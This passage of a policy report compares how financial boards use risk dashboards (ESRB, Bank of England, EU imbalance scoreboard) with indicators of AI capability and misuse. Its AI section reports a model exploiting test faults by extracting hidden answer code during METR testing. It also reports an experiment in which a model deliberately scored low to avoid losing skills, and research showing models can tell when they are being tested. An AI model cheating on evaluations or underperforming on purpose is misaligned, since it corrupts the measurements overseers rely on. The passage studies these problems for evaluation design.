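The other reading is that discretion left the guide with no influence. If authorities had replaced the gap with better evidence, researchers should be able to identify that evidence, but the studies disagree about what it was. They variously point to house prices and bad loans, credit growth, or, in some models only, household borrowing. They agree more on the influence of institutions, such as who sets the rate and who pays for supervision, which should not matter if officials were reading the risks correctly. A minority of countries with neutral rates also account for much of the higher average, and the median buffer was zero. *Activating the CCyB*, by bankregblog, noted that US authorities had never set the buffer above zero, even though the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis had repeatedly called for them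 to do so.

Döme and Sigmund calculated that if EU countries had followed the guide before 2008, banks would have held about €287 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. Döme and Sigmund conclude that the buffer could have saved taxpayers at least part of that cost.

The comparison is less favourable than it looks from the two totals. Döme and Sigmund call their figure an upper bound because it assumes that banks would have added the full buffer to their existing capital, whereas some would have met part of the requirement from capital they already held above the minimum. The total also combines buffers from different countries, although extra capital in a Spanish bank cannot cover losses in a German one. Germany's credit was well below trend before the crisis, so the guide would have required nothing for lending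 there. The calculation is also not an independent test, because the Committee chose its thresholds of 2 and 10 partly to fit the same crisis.

The evidence supports the first reading for the years it covers. Authorities had good reasons to set aside a guide that stayed at zero, and those with neutral rates had more capital to release when the pandemic came. The evidence does not show that guided discretion would work in a boom, when the guide would indicate a high buffer, banks and borrowers would object, and officials would be tempted to wait. The requirement to explain is meant to counter that temptation.

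The ESRB's grades are weak evidence of how good the explanations are. Norway received only a partial grade for its use of the guide as a common starting point, and Sweden did not publish the extra indicators, yet both were among the countries that kept a neutral rate throughout. Döme and Sigmund suggest that researchers analyse the text of authorities' announcements to find out which reasons the authorities gave and whether these changed over time.

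## How boards deliberate with a dashboard

An authority that sets a capital buffer must explain its decision against a published formula, but the ESRB works without one. Each quarter its members review several dozen indicators, argue about what they mean and agree on a joint assessment of the risks. They issue a warning only if enough members are persuaded.

### From data to warnings at the ESRB

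The EU regulation that founded the ESRB requires it, in addition to producing a dashboard, to rank the systemic risks it finds, issue warnings about the significant ones and, where appropriate, recommend remedies. The ESRB must also devise a colour code for levels of risk. The regulation does not tie any of these steps to a threshold.

The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), written by a High-Level Group of four senior members, describes how the quarterly assessment is produced. The Secretariat, the ESRB's permanent staff, starts from the previous quarter's assessment and asks whether any risk has grown, shrunk or changed in kind. Two working groups discuss the draft, and a small team drawn from both groups checks that it reflects their views. The ECB contributes a surveillance note. The draft then goes to the Advisory Technical Committee, where every member organisation has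 a representative, and finally to the General Board, chaired by the president of the ECB. The finished assessment marks each risk yellow (systemic), orange (elevated) or red (severe).

The General Board has 78 member institutions but only 37 votes, and 27 of those belong to national central banks or to other national authorities that take their place. A simple majority can issue a warning. Adopting a recommendation takes two-thirds of the votes cast, as does publishing a warning or a recommendation. If all 37 votes are cast, it takes 13 to block a recommendation, so no country can do so alone.

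A warning only draws attention to a danger, while a recommendation comes with a deadline and requires its recipients to *act or explain*. They must report what they have done, or justify doing nothing, to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (where national ministers meet), the European Commission and the ESRB. The ESRB cannot force anyone to comply. If it finds a justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, and if the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding.

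By December 2024, the ESRB had issued 30 recommendations on its own initiative but only four warnings. The first warning came in September 2016, more than five years after it began work. Three of the four concerned housing markets, in a total of 18 countries. The fourth, issued in September 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, was a general warning about the financial system.

### Why the ESRB disclaims its own numbers

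Oddly, the ESRB introduces more than forty pages of charts about systemic risk with a disclaimer that rules out using the dashboard as an early-warning system or for "any mechanical form of inference".

This is partly because the law requires a dashboard whether or not anyone trusts it to give warning. But the disclaimer is also accurate, since many of the indicators are ambiguous and some of the data are of uncertain quality. For example, the figures on the EU's 19 clearing houses come from the clearing houses' own disclosures, which the ESRB has not verified and which may contain errors.

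A published alarm could also do harm. The High-Level Group warned that talking about financial risks can, in extreme cases, set off a panic. If investors knew that a certain reading would produce a red alert, they would have a reason to sell before the indicator reached that level.

The numbers are still useful on these terms because they give 78 institutions with different interests the same facts to argue from. They also let outsiders check an official's claim that, for example, household debt is falling. But the disclaimer makes it hard for outsiders to hold the ESRB accountable to its own numbers.

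Few outsiders seem to read these dashboards. The ESRB review counted 316 views of a quarterly dashboard, compared with 7,077 for the ECB's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review*. The count covers only visitors who accepted cookies, so the true numbers are higher, but this should affect both publications.

### What the 2024 review wanted to change

The High-Level Group thought that the ESRB's "predominantly narrative approach" had served it well, but the group also found that risks that reach orange or red tend to stay there for a long time. It found few material changes between the start of 2018 and the middle of 2024, a period that included a pandemic and a war. For comparison, it cited the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used from 2002 to 2011, which changed nearly twice as often and were at red for only one month.

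The group attributed the persistence partly to the slow pace of change in finance and partly to habits of mind. Members who start from last quarter's assessment tend to stay close to it (anchoring) and to notice evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). Because they fear missing a risk, they make the list too long to be helpful. Because they want consensus, they tend towards an assessment nobody objects to.

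The group also asked basic questions about what would move a risk up or down a level, how a risk gets onto or off the list, and whether the colours are relative or absolute. It noticed that the list mixes shocks, such as a sudden market fall, with vulnerabilities, such as worsening loan quality. Under its founding regulation, the ESRB is expected to set criteria for the colours and then, where appropriate, put a colour on its warnings and recommendations. Fourteen years after the regulation, the group was still calling for work to define the categories.

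To remedy this, it proposed an agreed framework of indicators and thresholds. Ideally, when an indicator changed, everyone would know how the risk assessment would change and whether a warning would follow, so that authorities and banks could act before the ESRB told them to. This is close to guided discretion and hard to reconcile with the disclaimer on the dashboard. The group did say that human judgement would always remain part of the work. But people can plan around thresholds only if they are reliable, and even the best single indicator has been back-tested on just a few dozen crises.

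Improving the data may be easier. The ESRB has to justify each request for supervisory data on individual firms, a process the group called "cumbersome and slow". During the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023, the ESRB had no immediate access to the balance sheets of banks and insurers, so it could not assess how losses on their assets interacted with withdrawals of their funding.

### The Bank of England's core indicators

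The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has much stronger powers than the ESRB. It sets the UK's countercyclical buffer itself. The FPC can also issue binding directions on matters such as banks' leverage and the size of mortgages relative to house values, according to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*.

In the Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's powers to supplement capital requirements* (2014), as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, the committee says no set of indicators can be a perfect guide, because financial links are complex, the system keeps changing and risks take time to appear. Policy would therefore "not be mechanically tied" to any set of indicators. The committee still publishes a fixed list of core indicators, which it has revised from time to time.

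The Bank of England's *FPC core indicators* (2025) puts each reading next to its long-run average and its average in 2006, the year before the financial crisis began. These are some of the indicators for the buffer:

| Indicator | Average, 1987–2006 | Average, 2006 | Latest at June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP ratio | 112.8% | 151.2% | 119.6% |
| Credit-to-GDP gap (points) | 6.3 | 10.4 | −17.9 |
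| Private credit growth | 10.3% | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| Gross external debt to GDP | 179.6% | 311.0% | 278.5% |
| Long-term real interest rate | 1.45% | 1.23% | 2.06% |

The 2006 column is good design because it shows officials what the indicators looked like shortly before a disaster. But it covers only one disaster, and the next one may look different.

With a gap of −17.9, the Basel formula would give a buffer of zero. A&O Shearman's *Bank of England's FPC publishes July financial stability report* (2025) reports that the committee nevertheless kept the rate at 2%, noting that global risks had intensified and severe shocks had become more likely. The committee had good reason to give the gap little weight, because the boom before 2008 had distorted the trend, as it had in much of Europe.

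The committee also publishes its reasoning. The Bank of England's *FPC record December 2025* (2025) reports that the committee lowered its benchmark for banks' tier 1 capital from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%, partly because banks' average risk weights had fallen, some banks had become less systemically important and risk measurement had improved. Readers can test reasons this specific, for instance by asking how much of the fall in risk weights came from safer lending and how much from banks' own models.

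### The EU's scoreboard for economic imbalances

The EU's second dashboard covers whole economies. *Regulation (EU) No 1176/2011* (2011) requires the European Commission to publish a yearly scoreboard of indicators for imbalances such as heavy private debt or large trade deficits. Each indicator has a public threshold, but the regulation forbids the Commission to draw conclusions from a "mechanical reading" of the scoreboard. Its preamble adds that the indicators are tools and should not become goals of economic policy.

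If the Commission thinks a country may be at risk, it carries out an in-depth review to decide whether the country has imbalances and whether they are excessive. The Council may issue recommendations for ordinary imbalances. If the imbalances are excessive, the Commission can propose a stricter procedure, which may end in financial sanctions for euro area countries.

The European Court of Auditors' *Audit of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure (MIP)* (2018) examined how the procedure worked from 2012 to 2017. The European Commission found excessive imbalances 16 times between 2012 and 2016 but never proposed opening the stricter excessive imbalance procedure, and it gave the auditors little evidence to explain why.

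The auditors traced the problem to the last stage of the process. The Commission's economists gave clear advice that was consistent between countries and over time. That advice then passed through the commissioners' private offices to the commissioners, and the auditors saw no evidence of a formal procedure for considering it or of any record of the exchanges. The Commission had no written guidance on when to propose the stricter procedure, and it kept changing its categories of severity, from five in 2012 to six in 2013, a different six in 2014 and four in 2016.

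Some classifications did not follow from the published analysis. In 2015, the Commission moved Bulgaria up three levels at once, largely because one bank had failed. It kept Bulgaria there in 2016, although its own review showed that none of the financial risks it had feared had materialised. That year, it found no imbalances in the United Kingdom, which had the EU's largest current account deficit and house prices that were already inflated and still rising.

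The Commission believed it had discretion over whether to propose the procedure. Some of the people the auditors interviewed supported restraint, arguing that using the procedure in doubtful cases would damage its credibility. The auditors thought that never using it had already damaged its credibility. They recommended that the Commission publish its criteria, normally propose the procedure when it finds excessive imbalances, and explain publicly whenever it does not.

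Enforcement failed after the Commission had identified severe cases, at a stage where the commissioners had no duty to explain why they were not acting on a finding. The ban on mechanical reading is not to blame, since it applies to the scoreboard and did not stop the Commission from identifying those cases.

The auditors also criticised the scoreboard's old data and moving averages, which hid recent events. The European Commission now reads the figures alongside forecasts, as in its *Alert Mechanism Report 2026* (2025), which used projections up to 2027 to interpret data for 2024. The results still change slowly. Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through European Semester budgetary process* lists seven countries for in-depth review in that cycle, all of which the Commission had already identified as having imbalances.

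### Inaction bias and the duty to explain

*Inaction bias* is the tendency of officials to wait too long because the drawbacks of acting are visible now, while the benefit is a crisis that does not happen. A limit on mortgages upsets would-be buyers, builders and banks within weeks, and nobody can point to the people it saved from default. Success makes the bias worse because, as the ESRB's High-Level Group observed, the longer a policy works, the less willing people are to believe that they should bear its costs.

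The ESRB's main remedy is the duty to act or explain, along with majority voting, which stops one reluctant member from blocking a decision. The group reported that recipients had fully complied with recommendations in 61% of cases, largely complied in 16% and partially complied in 3%. In the remaining 20%, they had not acted but had given a sufficient explanation. The ESRB had judged only one jurisdiction non-compliant in its history.

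These figures are less impressive than they sound. The ESRB awards the grades, and national authorities of the kind it grades hold most of the votes on its General Board. The review's four authors also had votes on that board. An almost perfect record may mean that recipients take the duty seriously, or that the ESRB asks for things they are willing to do and accepts most excuses.

The housing warnings are better evidence, because they led to measures that anyone can look up. All 18 countries tightened their policies after a warning, mostly by raising capital buffers or limiting what households could borrow. The ESRB later judged the measures sufficient and appropriate in eight countries and inadequate in ten, and sent recommendations to eight of those ten. Some of these countries might have tightened anyway, since their housing markets were already causing concern, but the warnings probably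 helped. The group added that national authorities facing political obstacles may welcome a recommendation, because it gives them outside support.

Denmark has a national version of the comply-or-explain rule. In June 2021, its Systemic Risk Council (2021) recommended that lenders restrict interest-only mortgages to people borrowing less than 60% of their home's value. The government had three months to comply or explain why it would not. If the government's response falls short, the council must publish an evaluation of the consequences for systemic risk.

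The Commission had no such duty. It did not take the next step in any of the 16 cases, and did not have to justify this. The lack of a duty may have contributed, but the comparison with the ESRB is imperfect because proposing a procedure that can end in sanctions against a government is much harder than sending it a recommendation.

### Political pressure

Ministers have reasons to want a boom to last until the next election. The European Union's rules for the ESRB forbid General Board members to hold posts in central government or the financial industry, or to take instructions from any government. In Denmark, representatives of the economic ministries sit on the Systemic Risk Council, but according to the council's *Members of the Council*, they may not vote on certain warnings and recommendations.

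Britain uses publicity to deter political pressure. The governor of the Bank of England and the finance minister discussed the FPC's latest buffer decision on 5 July 2017, and six weeks later the government released the *Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England* (2017). A minister can still apply pressure in private, but publishing a record makes that riskier.

Recorded votes would show which members always vote to wait, but the ESRB does not publish its members' votes. Its meetings are confidential, and any account it releases must not identify individual members. This secrecy can be defended, because a central bank governor who votes to warn their own country may need protection at home. But it also means outsiders cannot check whether governors are lenient towards their own countries, or whether publishing the votes would change how they behave.

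Most of the evidence on political pressure concerns how institutions are designed, and little of it covers results. The audit of the Commission supports the worry about politicians, because consistent technical advice lost its influence once it reached them. But Edge and Liang's study of capital buffers found that authorities with direct power over the buffer rate were more likely to act, even when that authority was a finance ministry. Clear responsibility for the decision may therefore matter as much as distance from politics.

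### Selective reading and the calm panel

With enough indicators, a board can find support for almost any decision. Suppose officials in 2006 had seen the FPC's table. Those who wanted to act could have pointed to external debt, which was 311% of GDP against an average of about 180%. Others could have argued for waiting because the real interest rate was close to normal and markets were unusually calm. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect American share prices to move, averaged less than 13 that year, against a long-run average of 19.1.

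A fixed core list makes it harder to pick only the convenient readings, because everyone can see which ones an official has left out. Publishing the analysis also helps. Without the Commission's published findings, the auditors could not have shown that its decisions on Bulgaria and the United Kingdom did not fit those findings. This is good evidence that publication helps outsiders detect selective reading, though publication evidently did not prevent it here. The High-Level Group's agreed thresholds might do more to prevent it, since members would have to decide what counts as high before they knew which countries would be embarrassed by the readings.

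The VIX figure also shows how low readings can falsely reassure people. Many market measures, like the CISS, are low before a crisis, so a board that gives every chart equal attention will see many low readings late in a boom. The FPC's table reduces this danger by listing indicators of stretched balance sheets separately from those of market conditions. The High-Level Group asked whether the ESRB should likewise separate vulnerabilities from shocks.

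The group's more ambitious proposal was a stress test of the whole financial system, which would estimate how large a shock would cause a given amount of damage. It would show that a system was fragile even when conditions were calm. The ESRB does not yet have such a test and would need more data and staff to run one. In the meantime, the FPC's 2% buffer offers simpler protection.

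## Choosing indicators of AI capability

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike credit, which financial boards can count in money even though they disagree about what a credit boom means. Testers use four kinds of substitute: the computing power used to train a model, its score on a set of test tasks, an index that combines many such scores, and the length of the tasks it can finish.

### Training compute

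*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to produce a model. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider who does not know those figures can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips usually reach.

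A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the model cannot change this figure by behaving differently during a test. Both properties are useful to a supervisor. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold.

The link between compute and capability has weakened. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, and still outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding.

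Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains this by the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of text, and in post-training the developer refines it for particular kinds of work. New post-training methods for step-by-step reasoning, which appeared around September 2024, let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old post-training. A supervisor who watched only compute would have concluded that capability had fallen when it had risen.

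The comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's estimated spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Honest estimates of the same model's training compute could therefore differ widely.

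Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with fewer than 4 × 10²⁴. Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a finished model, which matters because reasoning models can often solve harder problems when they run for longer. A supervisor can sensibly use training compute to decide which models to test first, but a low figure is poor evidence that a model is weak.

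### Benchmark scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Benchmarks measure performance directly, and most are cheap to run. Their main weakness is *saturation*, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

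FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was a useful indicator for 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. A board that reviewed this test once a year would have had almost no readings between those two scores.

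The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set with 43 problems in the top tier, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections cannot explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%. But they would matter to a regulator who had set a threshold at, say, 90%, because enough wrong answers in the marking key can make that threshold unreachable.

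Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes tasks to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the first score as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing developers, but the second is more relevant for judging what a capable user could get the model to do.

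### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks saturate, no single test covers both old and new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects different tests through the models that took more than one of them. It assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, related by this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores together.

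Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks. An older model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, so the hard one must be 2 units more difficult. A newer model, tested only on the hard one, scores 50%. Its capability is therefore 2 units above the older model's, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

The index keeps old results useful for longer, but it can't recover information from saturated tests. On the curve, raising a score from 98% to 99% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions near the top can greatly change a model's estimated capability. If every benchmark in the index is nearly saturated, the position of the best model is largely guesswork.

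The index also assumes that ability is one quantity. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at biology can get the same value as a model with the opposite profile, although a biosecurity official would want to distinguish them. The CISS and other composites have the same cancelling problem.

A five-point rise at the top of the ECI scale also need not be the same improvement as five points lower down because, as with IQ, the statistical model determines how far apart the values are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb for the units. Among the models in a well-known data set from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, about five ECI points went with a doubling in the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

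### METR's time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. Its *50% time horizon* for a model is how long a person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and it may fail at a much shorter task.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, METR first pays people to do the tasks and records their times. It then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

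chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's but uses measured human time instead of estimated difficulty. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. If *k* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about two hours.

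Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, according to METR's current fit, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

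Few indicators of AI capability have lasted as long as METR's time horizon or are as easy to explain, but its recent estimates are much less certain than the early ones. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test has few very long tasks and that METR has often estimated how long they take people rather than measured it. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of the model's ability.

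Adding tasks also changes the readings for earlier models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These revisions made the historical trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated as well.

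Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for AI barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in the horizon while models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range may reflect the scale used to measure it.

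Cheating is a newer problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
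| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it did not do, although finding exploitable faults is itself a skill that worries cybersecurity officials. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

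*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November 2026 update, which had longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

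### Why a result can be too low or too high

A model can score below its true ability if testers don't bring out its best performance, a problem called weak *elicitation*. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a different harness added 37 percentage points. Safeguards can also lower a model's score if testers mistake a refusal for inability. To avoid this, OpenAI also gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions.

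A model may also underperform deliberately. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% right, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. The situation was artificial and the model is now old, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

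A model could more easily underperform on purpose in dangerous-capability tests if it could recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an area under the curve of 0.83 and people achieved 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. METR later observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment.

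Contamination pushes scores up, because a model may remember the answers to test questions that were in its training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with new questions written to match the style and difficulty of a popular benchmark. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new questions, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop. Contamination can therefore distort a ranking even when it hardly affects the best score.

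An accurate test score can also overstate what a model can do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks are marked automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalise a mistake heavily. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data from inside two companies. He found that AI agents were 80% successful on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where he adjusted the figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's time horizon from capability-index scores gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

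The gap is real, but much of it may come from basing the estimates on people who work at different speeds. METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist may be as much as ten times faster. If company researchers estimate task lengths by their own speed, a difference of that size would leave gaps of only three to four times unexplained.

A score that understates a model's capability can lead a supervisor to miss a danger, and one that overstates it can cause a false alarm. A single success, if achieved without cheating, shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that one set of testers, with one harness and budget, did not get the model to do it.

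### Measures that only developers can supply

Some of the most important indicators depend on AI companies' internal data. Sarma and colleagues argue that the best leading indicator of sudden gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, developers and supervisors will have less time to test each model. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

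That share is hard to define. An AI system might write most of the code in a project while people choose the question, interpret the results and find the critical fault. Counting lines of code, hours of human work or completed projects would give different percentages.

OpenAI publishes a narrower measure in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update that estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

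The company also reports how much its researchers use the agents. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. This measures effort, much as training compute does, and it can rise because staff run wasteful experiments or because a new model costs more per word.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an internal capability index after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that figure very uncertain.

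Access to unreleased models affected the answer. TheZvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump rather than a lasting change of pace. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

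The figure of 1.9 also has weaknesses. It compares slopes on an index, so it is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This partly conflicts with the analysis by METR, which was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

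Readers cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admits the public must rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI enables it to make two years of progress in one. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below that twofold rate.

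Outsiders could check such measures without publishing trade secrets. An auditor could draw a random sample of tasks from a company's logs, ask independent specialists to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and time other specialists on some of the same tasks. The company would have to define "task" and "success" before the measurement period began. It would also have to keep records of failed attempts, since leaving them out would make any agent look reliable.

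A common reporting format would help reveal unusual claims. If one company reported far more automation than another with similar models and spending, the auditor could ask why. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and publish such indicators. Until it does, each company can choose the measure that suits it, much as banks chose the risk models that lowered their capital requirements.

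### Criteria for an indicator

The best current models should fail a good share of an indicator's tasks, so that scores have room to rise, and any threshold should lie where scores still separate one model from another. Because even hard tests now saturate quickly, supervisors should prepare the replacement early and run both tests on the same models for a while. Otherwise they won't know what the old threshold corresponds to on the new test.

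An indicator also needs a link to a stated harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers ask experts what currently stops people from causing severe harm, then test whether a model removes that obstacle. If novices fail to make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, a test of how well the model guides laboratory work is more informative than a mathematics exam. General benchmarks are still useful for screening. A new model that scores consistently below an older one that experts judged safe may not need the more expensive tests, unless it has improved in a narrow and dangerous field.

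Someone else should be able to repeat the result, which requires the testers to decide on the harness, the wording of prompts, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating before they see any scores. The Forum also advises asking the same question in several ways, so that a score does not depend on one phrasing. A board could reasonably ask for two scores, one under fixed conditions for comparison and one from the strongest elicitation available for judging danger.

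Independence is harder to secure. The Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, but both groups still work for the company that wants to sell it. METR is outside the companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, although AI companies give it free computing credits. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warns the public not to treat the test as formal oversight.

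These criteria can conflict. Keeping questions secret protects them from contamination but makes the marking harder for outsiders to check. METR's open-ended tasks leave more room for scores to rise than its older ones and are closer to real research, but people have to mark some of them, and other experts might give different marks. A repeatable test with automatic marking is a better basis for a threshold that obliges someone to act. Open-ended tasks are more useful to a board that has time to question the markers.

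## Choosing indicators of AI misuse risk

A capability score describes a model, but misuse also depends on people. For a model to contribute to an attack, somebody must want to do harm, get access to the model, get past its safeguards and carry out any steps the plan requires away from the computer.

### The chain from a model to harm

A supervisor can treat these conditions as links in a chain and look for an indicator of each. *Leading* indicators change before harm occurs, and *lagging* ones record it afterwards.

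| Link | Indicator | Leading or lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants to do harm | Misuse attempts that developers or police detect | Lagging for the attempt, leading for a later attack that succeeds |
| That person can use a capable model | Terms of access; how soon a freely downloadable (*open-weight*) model matches the best restricted one | Leading |
| The model has the dangerous knowledge | Scores on hazardous-knowledge tests | Leading |
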